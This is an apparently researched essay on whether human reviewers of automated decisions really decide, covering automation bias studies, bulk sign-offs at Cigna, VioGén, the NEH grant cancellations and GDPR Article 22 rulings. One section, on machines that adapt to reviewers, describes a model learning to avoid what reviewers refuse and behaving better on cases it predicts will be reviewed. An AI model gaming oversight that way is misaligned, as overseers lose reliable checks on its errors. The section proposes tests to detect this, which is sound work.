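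A machine can also mislead people by failing to raise an alarm. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But for the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

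One possible explanation for this puzzling improvement is that the AI gave each alarm a score out of 100, and low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so after the AI displayed prompts with scores of 10 and 35. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed. They advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms by themselves. But cases with more prompts also took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more and 25 seconds for those with none.

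When an online filter removes a message, it in effect raises an alarm, and when it lets a message through, it raises none. If these findings carry over, moderators will be better at restoring harmless jokes the filter removed than at noticing a predator it passed as safe. Findings from ten readers and deliberately difficult cases can't establish how large that difference would be.

### Refusing often, but not where it matters

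Some reviewers reject many of a machine's recommendations and still fail to correct its mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third decided alone, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

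Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their choices still shifted in the AI's direction. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI tended to favour men.

Whether the discriminatory advice counts as a mistake depends on the goal. Participants earned more if the person they hired had done well at adding numbers, or if the borrower they chose had repaid more. The generic AI predicted these results with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. Rejecting advice because it seemed unfair could therefore cost them money. In follow-up interviews, participants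 said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Some participants who seemed to miss the discrimination may therefore have noticed it but not considered it a reason to reject the advice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends such guidance, along with data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

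Other researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

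These results are good evidence that people don't defer to a machine merely because it is a machine. They are weaker evidence that a veto would work, because someone who defers equally to experts and algorithms will still let an algorithm's errors through. Selective adherence could also lead moderators to refuse most wrongful bans but confirm those that fit a stereotype. An operator would notice this only by measuring the catch rate separately for different groups of players.

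The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to look for a particular kind of error.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

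*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result 0.54 worse when the AI was better.

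Cabrera and colleagues ran two of the experiments with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI's 73% on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

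The machine's accuracy matters for another reason. Where refusing a wrong decision produces the right one, review increases the number of right decisions only if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

If a machine errs in 27% of its decisions, a reviewer must be 2.7 times as likely to refuse a wrong decision as a right one to refuse equal numbers of each. The required ratio rises to 9 at an error rate of 10%, 99 at 1% and 499 at 0.2%. A reviewer who improves a mediocre machine's results can therefore make an excellent machine's results worse while being just as skilled. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

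This test counts every error equally, so human review that fails it may still be worthwhile if it catches a few severe errors. Moderators may also be better than the machine at some cases and worse at others. They may resemble the people identifying birds when they have time to read a whole conversation, and the people guessing at hotel reviews when they have only half a minute.

### Heatmaps, explanations and feedback

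Making their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect radiologists from its mistakes. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led a 2026 trial in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they decided first, they revised their judgement towards the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases.

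When readers also saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, those figures fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. Sessions were at least a month apart, but every reader worked first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, so some of this large improvement may have come from practice.

Many proposed remedies involve telling reviewers more about the machine. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The European Data Protection Supervisor also recommends confidence levels and training. But neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

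Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Conditions with explanations but no such feedback had results 0.31 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Conditions with both had results 0.3 standard deviations better, although the margin of error includes zero. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people may need to see the outcomes to learn which explanations to distrust.

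None of those studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, most laboratory results underestimate what trained reviewers could achieve. Feedback is harder to give in a live system, because nobody knows the right answer to most cases when the reviewer decides. Seeded errors are an exception, because the operator can tell reviewers at once whether they caught one.

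### Errors rarer than in most laboratories

Most experimenters make their machines wrong far more often than a company would tolerate.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Machine outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | one planted per session | 14% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% | at least 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
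| Pesapane's trial, in AuntMinnieEurope, with advice first and no heatmaps | 6 radiologists | 30% | 64% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 48 physicians | 100% | 58% |

The higher catch rates come from people with medical training who judged cases as their main task and encountered an error every few cases. The lowest rate comes from people who were busy with something else, had to approve one prompt after another and encountered a single planted error. Expertise, attention and the frequency of errors all differ between these trials, so the table can't show which matters most. A moderator in the online world has the advantage of a single task, as the medical participants did, but encounters errors even less often than many of Anthropic's testers did.

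Catch rates for rare errors also take a long time to measure. Estimating one to within ten percentage points requires about 100 errors. If the machine is wrong 0.2% of the time, a reviewer must work through 50,000 cases to see that many, which takes about 70 six-hour working days at half a minute a case.

Planting errors is faster, but it makes errors more common. If an operator adds one known error to every hundred cases in that stream, reviewers meet errors about six times as often as before. Wolfe and colleagues' finding suggests that reviewers will then catch a larger share of them, so a short test would overstate how well they perform on an ordinary day. An operator who planted errors permanently might benefit from this effect, because reviewers would keep meeting errors often enough to keep looking for them.

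## Where officials approve machine decisions in bulk, do they still decide?

Outside the laboratory, researchers and journalists rarely know how many errors a reviewer missed, because nobody planted the errors in advance as experimenters do. But they can often find out what officials saw, how long they spent on each case and what happened if they refused. Sometimes that is enough to show whether anyone was really deciding.

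### Three hundred thousand denials in a hundred hours

In many American states, a health insurer may not reject a claim on medical grounds until a company doctor has reviewed it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing such rejections in batches. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system sent the claim to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one recalled that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

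Cigna's records showed over 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Its doctors spent about 100 hours on them in total, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, including one for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, who is also a physician. When he appealed, Cigna replied that his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

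Before PXDX, a medical denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it, so the company paid many cheap claims without question. The expense of a real review had protected patients, and signing in bulk removed that protection while keeping the doctor's signature. In 2014, when Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, its officials estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim.

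Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payments for routine screenings. It also said its reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, but it did not explain what a doctor could assess in 1.2 seconds.

Appeals could not make up for the missing review, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later described a letter to Cigna from congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers about a different group of denials, for treatments that need advance approval. When patients appealed those denials, about 80% were overturned. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so that rate can't be assumed for all 300,000 PXDX denials.

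### A profile and a risk score that officials could change

Polish job-centre clerks could change what the computer proposed, but the rules made this hard. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by their "employment potential". The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The algorithm scored answers to set questions, and the one about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A clerk who knew of a problem outside that list would have had to change the profile to account for it.

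People who were wrongly profiled could do little about it themselves. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling kept many unemployed people out of job programmes and that they had no right to appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 job centres, interviewed clerks and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal.

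Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. A formula turns the answers to a questionnaire into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give her, from occasional checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers may raise the level if they think she is in more danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept the computed level in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

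Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) treats the 95% acceptance rate as a sign that officers are handing their judgement over to the system. They may be, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. Officers who change 5% of the scores could be correcting every mistake if the formula is wrong in only 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of its mistakes if it underestimates the danger to 20% of women. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. As of 2024, the Spanish government had neither released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness nor let outsiders audit the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

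Eticas points out that a 2015 Spanish law requires safeguards, including audits, for automated decisions by public bodies, but only when no human takes part. The officer's involvement therefore exempts VioGén from the law, even though the officer almost never changes the score.

### An official who saw the mistakes and signed anyway

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American agency that funds research and public projects, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful, and described how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

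NEH staff had first rated grants made under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new administration's cost-cutting unit, then looked for more grants to cancel. One of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that staff had rated as unrelated, asking of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The employee requested a yes or no and a brief explanation but did not define DEI.

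ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed American building codes. It also answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the writings help explain Jewish thought. The DOGE employees might have caught such mistakes by reading the full applications, but they never opened them.

The DOGE employees were looking for grants to cancel, so automation bias doesn't fully explain this. Asking whether something relates "at all" to a vague category also tends to produce a yes. A chatbot can supply a reason for almost any decision within seconds, and someone who already favours the decision has little motive to check it. Only about 40 of the previous administration's grants escaped cancellation, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

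Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the NEH's acting chairman signed the termination notices. But The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, says he had told DOGE that many of its explanations "mischaracterized" the grants. He also wrote to DOGE that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". McMahon concluded that DOGE officials had exercised decisive authority without any legal right to it. More time or a better display would not have helped the chairman, because he recognised the errors but could not have stopped the terminations by refusing.

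### Call screeners who overruled a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flags the call, and a worker who wants to dismiss it needs a supervisor's approval. For a time, a fault made the tool read some entries in the county's records as zero, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) used the fault to study how trained staff handle a machine's mistakes in real cases, where planting errors would be unethical.

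Workers overruled the tool by not investigating 34% of all the calls it flagged and 43% of those it flagged because of the fault. The difference is modest, and few calls had mistaken flags. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis by the same researchers, counted only 41. It found hints that these flags had led to some unnecessary investigations, but the sample was too small to be sure.

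The workers did much better when the fault made a score too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the calls they investigated, more than half of the underrated ones led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others. The radiologists in the breast-screening experiment were bad at catching this kind of error, in which the machine fails to raise an alarm.

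The workers probably did better because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the records that the tool had misread. If the tool treated a family's history as blank, a worker could open the file and see that it wasn't. Many workers had also learned the job, including how to read the files, before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the records, the time to read them and the earlier training all helped, but they could not test each factor separately. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool's arrival will do as well.

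Cigna's doctors lacked the on-screen records and the time that Allegheny's hotline workers had. Between August 2016 and December 2017, the hotline's whole staff handled 10,946 calls that had a score and left the decision to the worker, or about 640 a month. The doctor who rejected van Terheyden's claim denied more than 90 times that many claims in one month. The NEH's acting chairman had more information than the machine but less authority than Allegheny's workers, who could dismiss an unflagged call themselves and needed only a supervisor's consent to dismiss a flagged one.

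A "mistaken" score in this research is one that differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault, though the correct calculation may also have misjudged the family. The fault didn't affect families at random, because a false zero could change the score only for a family with a history on file. The underrated families may therefore have seemed more worrying from the start. This makes the comparison with correctly scored calls less reliable, but the workers clearly weren't following the score blindly.

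The workers' judgement also reduced a racial gap in investigations. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated only the highest-scoring calls, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before the tool arrived. These figures do not show whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate.

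### Two reviewers with the same veto rate

The Allegheny workers overruled a third of flags, while Spanish police changed one score in twenty. A low veto rate can have good causes, so this difference doesn't prove that the workers were the better check. In ordinary years, the NEH's chairs accepted more than 90% of their advisory council's recommendations. Adam Wolfson, who has served as acting chairman, testified that the chairs trusted the experts and staff who had already examined each proposal.

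The veto rate reveals little by itself because it adds correct refusals, *p* × *h*, to mistaken ones, (1 − *p*) × *f*:

*v* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The table shows two very different reviewers with the same total. Each sees 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*h*) | 80% | 10% |
| False refusal rate (*f*) | 0.2% | 0.91% |
| Wrong decisions refused | 80 | 10 |
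| Right decisions refused | about 20 | about 90 |
| Veto rate (*v*) | about 1% | about 1% |
| Wrong decisions let through | 20 | 90 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | about 80% | about 10% |

Reviewer B exercises some judgment, because B is 11 times as likely to refuse a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions are so common that nine in ten of B's refusals are mistakes. If refusing a wrong decision corrects it and refusing a right one creates an error, Reviewer A removes about 60 errors on balance and B adds about 80.

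If the operator knows the error rate from another source, the veto rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of cases they refuse, so the catch rate *h* can be at most the veto rate divided by the error rate, *v*/*p*. If 1% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer refuses 0.1% of all decisions, the catch rate is at most 10%. If the reviewer refuses 1%, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

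Frequent refusals can be just as misleading. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most were no better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

### A veto that works without being used

A low veto rate may also mean that the veto is working before anyone uses it. People who expect a refusal may not make the proposal at all. Suppose a bad proposal brings its proposer a gain *G* if the reviewer approves it and a loss *K* if the reviewer refuses it, perhaps in wasted work or lost trust. Making bad proposals pays only if

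(1 − *h*) × *G* > *h* × *K*

which means that *h* must be below *G*/(*G* + *K*). If a refusal costs three times what an approval brings, the limit is 25%. A reviewer who would catch 30% of bad proposals will then receive none from a proposer who knows this. The error rate falls to zero, and the reviewer's only remaining refusals are mistakes.

The United States' Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may carry out wiretaps and searches for foreign intelligence. It is a useful test because it has a reputation as a rubber stamp and publishes figures about its work. Press reports often noted that it approved over 99% of applications. Its presiding judge, Walton (2013), replied in letters to the Senate that this figure covered only final applications.

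The government usually submits a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff asks questions about it and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge then signals whether the request is likely to succeed, and the government can add facts, accept narrower powers, ask for a hearing or drop the request. Between July and September 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could be a "judgment call". James Boasberg, another judge who served on the court, put the share at about 20%, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

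The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) publishes figures for final applications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also includes changes to drafts in its figures, and it counts a draft as denied if the government abandons it after a warning from the court.

| | Applications | Modified or denied, fully or in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 | 3% |
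| 2025, surveillance and searches, including drafts | 257 | 100 | 39% |
| 2024, surveillance and searches, including drafts | 307 | 79 | 26% |

Looking only at final applications would therefore miss most of the court's influence in 2025. But many of the changes were probably small. Of the 100 changes that year, three were complete denials and 82 were modifications, which can be as minor as a new reporting duty or a shorter time limit.

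These figures only partly support the idea of anticipated refusal. Many of the changes came after a judge or staff lawyer had raised a concern, so the court was still using its power, only earlier and out of public view. Neither count includes applications that government lawyers never drafted because they expected the court to reject them. The figures also don't show whether the court catches the errors that matter most. Often the only people at a hearing besides the judge are a government lawyer and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. If the agency has left out an inconvenient fact, there may be nobody present with a reason to mention it.

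The court also has a light caseload compared with any automated system's, receiving about five of these applications a week in 2025. It keeps the judge's notes on each one in case the government asks for a renewal, so a government lawyer who submits a poor application can expect the next judge to know about it.

### Which machines adapt to a reviewer

Many automated systems can't adjust their decisions to avoid rejection. VioGén applies fixed weights to the answers on a form, and Cigna's system compared claims with a list. ChatGPT received each grant description without being told what had happened to the others, so rejecting its first thousand answers would not have changed the next one. When officials rarely reject such a system's decisions, the reason can't be that the system adjusted them to be acceptable.

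The people who run a fixed system can still adapt it. When Cigna's staff considered adding the nerve test to the list, they did think about how people would react. In the presentation that ProPublica describes, they warned of "a negative customer experience", but ProPublica mentions no concern that doctors might refuse to sign.

Other systems receive feedback. Developers may train a model on reviewers' approvals and refusals, and an AI agent may change its plan after a user rejects a step. A capable model might also use a description of the review process to work out what a reviewer will accept. In each case, the system adapts to what reviewers refuse, which may differ from what is wrong.

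Suppose developers train a model on the decisions of the two reviewers in the table. Reviewer B's refusals would teach it to avoid 90 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, while B's approvals would reward 90 errors. Training on Reviewer A's decisions would work much better, but A's approvals would still reward 20 errors. The next version might then make more of the errors that A misses, through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, and the veto rate would fall just as it would if the model had improved.

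An operator can test whether the prospect of a veto restrains a system by comparing error rates. If the system makes fewer mistakes in cases it predicts a person will review than in similar cases where it doesn't, it probably does. To preserve this effect, the operator must keep the system from being able to tell which cases will go unreviewed.

### Better evidence than a count of refusals

The easiest evidence to collect is how long reviewers spend on each case. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short for anyone to read a medical file. Review times can reveal that no review took place, though they can't prove that a review was good. Averages can also hide differences between cases, since the doctors would have had the same average if they had spent ten minutes on one claim in a thousand and 0.6 seconds on each of the others. It is therefore better to record the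 time for every case and whether the reviewer opened the file. Such a log would also help a court decide whether a person had really reviewed an Uber driver's dismissal, or help an inquiry establish how officers approved targets in war. Setting a minimum time per case would help less, since a hurried reviewer can wait before clicking.

Checking whether refusals were correct takes little time because there are few of them. In the online world, 20 reviewers working at half a minute a case review 14,400 cases a day. If they refuse 1%, someone has to check 144 refusals, which takes 12 hours at five minutes each. That would quickly distinguish reviewer A, who is right in 80% of refusals, from reviewer B, who is right in 10%. It would not show how many errors either had approved.

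An operator can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security has done this for years, using software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray pictures of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the image was a test. The trial of Claude Code's permission prompts worked in much the same way, with one planted command for each of its 1,053 testers. Because the operator plants the errors, the result doesn't depend on how often the machine is wrong, and it remains valid even if the machine has learned to avoid refusals. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind, but nobody could choose which calls it affected.

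If the online world's operator planted one error in every 200 reviewed cases, its 20 reviewers would see 72 planted errors a day between them. Five days would be enough to measure the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points. Measuring one reviewer's catch rate to within ten points would take about 28 working days, so planting errors is better for judging a team than for ranking its members.

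Planted errors are only informative if they resemble real ones. If a company plants only obvious threats, its reviewers will score well and may still miss an adult slowly gaining a child's trust. Decisions that users successfully appealed are more realistic test cases, but they leave out the mistakes nobody complains about. The company must also make sure that a planted ban never takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it.

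Blind second review can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Another person decides the case without seeing what the machine or the first reviewer decided. Among 1,000 decisions that reviewer A approved, about two would be wrong, compared with about nine for reviewer B. But if second reviewers wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions, they will also raise about ten false alarms for every 1,000 decisions, so a third person must settle the disagreements.

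Blind review can also show whether the machine influences reviewers. Suppose two moderators who judge the same cases separately, without seeing the machine's decisions, disagree on about 5% of them, while moderators who see its decisions reject only 1%. If seeing the decisions made no difference, each moderator working blind would also disagree with the machine on about 1% of cases, so the two could disagree with each other on no more than about 2%. The 5% rate therefore means that seeing the machine's decisions changes some of the moderators' judgments. That may be an improvement if the machine is more accurate than they are, but the operator can't count a moderator's approval as an independent second opinion.

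## What does European data protection law require of the person who steps in?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Companies accused of breaking this rule often reply that a person made the decision. Judges and regulators have therefore had to work out what a person must do for that to be true.

### A prohibition with three exceptions

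Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), treated this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. A company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

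A company that relies on a contract or on consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. The Court held that any law authorising automated decisions must include the same three rights.

Most decisions in the online world are too minor for Article 22. Deleting a line of chat rarely seriously affects anyone, but a permanent ban might count. The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators list the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, and a ban cancels the player's contract. It also cuts off the income of anyone who sells games or items there. If 3,000 of the million daily decisions are bans of this kind, Article 22 applies to those 3,000, and the company can automate the rest without breaching it.

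Under the guidelines, a large caseload may be a reason to make decisions without human involvement. For example, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to weed out irrelevant ones, and the contract exception may then apply. The business must still show that no less intrusive method would be effective.

The GDPR's preamble says that such decisions should not concern a child, but the article doesn't repeat this. The regulators concluded that there is no absolute ban. They advise companies generally not to use the exceptions for children, but accept that an automated decision may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. Automatically locking a child's account when a stranger seems to be grooming them might qualify.

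### Before the decision, or after a complaint

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making. Human involvement is a person's part in making the decision. If that part is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated and the special rules don't apply. Human intervention is a review that someone requests after software has decided alone.

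The two roles involve very different amounts of work. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 daily bans, or 30, are wrong, and that 40% of wrongly banned players and 5% of the others ask for a review. Reviewers then receive about 160 requests a day, 12 of them from wrongly banned players.

| | Involvement in every ban | Intervention on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 3,000 | about 160 |
| Time for each | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
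| Hours of work a day | 250 | about 53 |
| Cost at €24 an hour | €6,000 | about €1,280 |
| Wrong bans that reach a person | 30 | 12 |

The company's 20 reviewers have 120 hours a day between them, which isn't enough to review every ban properly. If they reviewed only the requests, they could handle them all and spend four times as long on each case. They would also see a wrong decision about once in 13 cases instead of once in 100, which should make errors easier to notice. But they would never see the cases of 18 wrongly banned players.

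Some people don't ask for human intervention because they don't know they have a right to it. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, a survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of this right. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants companies to explain it when they tell someone about a decision.

A high volume of requests can overwhelm human intervention too. The ICO gives companies a month to act on a request, with two more months if it is complex or the person has made several. If the online world's staff can handle only 100 of the 160 daily requests, the queue grows by 60 a day, and after 50 days a new request has to wait a month. To meet the deadline, the company then has to hire more reviewers or hurry the ones it has. Even an answer that meets the deadline may come too late for a driver who has had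 no income for a month.

### Why a company might want a nominal reviewer

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the Amsterdam District Court's March 2021 rulings on claims by drivers for two taxi apps, Uber and Ola. Ola's software penalised drivers for rides it considered invalid, with no person taking part. The court therefore ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and how they affected the decision. Uber said that a team of employees had decided to remove the drivers who were suing it. The court accepted this and held that those drivers had no right to an explanation of the algorithm.

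A company that can point to a reviewer thus escapes the prohibition, the required safeguards and the duty to explain the system's logic. In the online world, having a moderator spend ten seconds on each of the 3,000 bans costs €200 a day, while five minutes on each costs €6,000. If a court accepts the ten-second look, the company also avoids the €1,280 a day for reviews on request, so the cheapest arrangement protects players least. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned the ICO about this loophole, in which a person presses a button while the system makes every meaningful decision.

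The 2018 guidelines try to close this loophole. Companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and an employee who routinely applies the computer's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. Spain's data protection authority repeats the test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Companies should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

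Authority, competence and access to data are fairly easy for an inspector to check, but they don't guarantee that a reviewer will notice mistakes. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had all three, but still accepted 42% of the AI's errors in the last block. A company could employ reviewers like these and still formally satisfy the guidelines.

The reviewer's influence on decisions is closer to what matters, but it is harder to prove, since a low veto rate could come from a careful reviewer or from one who approves decisions without checking them. The guidelines don't call for companies to measure the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, which would distinguish the two.

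### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the personal data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed OQ's score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

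The Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. A score with that much weight significantly affects the applicant, even though another organisation sends the refusal.

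The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring. The bank might owe an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Under the ruling, what lenders do with a score matters as well as what they are allowed to do. A loan officer may be free to ignore the score, but that freedom doesn't protect applicants if officers rarely use it. The Court did not forbid credit scoring, because the three exceptions still apply. It also did not decide whether the bank's staff simply followed the score. The automated decision was SCHUFA's calculation, in which nobody at the bank took part.

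"Draws strongly" is still a vague test, because the Court gave no percentage. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a bank's staff are deferring to the score, but the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether they are. If the score determines the outcome of the application, the applicant needs to know what went into it.

It is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single company. The gap that worried the judges arose because one organisation calculated the score and another used it. If the online world bought risk scores from a supplier and banned almost everyone with a high one, the supplier's score might count as the decision. If the company calculated its own scores, it could explain them itself, and a court might focus on whether its moderators had any real influence.

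### One review team, two verdicts

Uber's dispute with its drivers shows how much can depend on the evidence. Uber used software to look for signs of fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigated each case, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

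Gellert and colleagues explain that the drivers had not contested Uber's description, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The judges therefore did not need to find out how long the employees spent on a case or how often they disagreed with the software, so the ruling is weak evidence that review by two people is enough.

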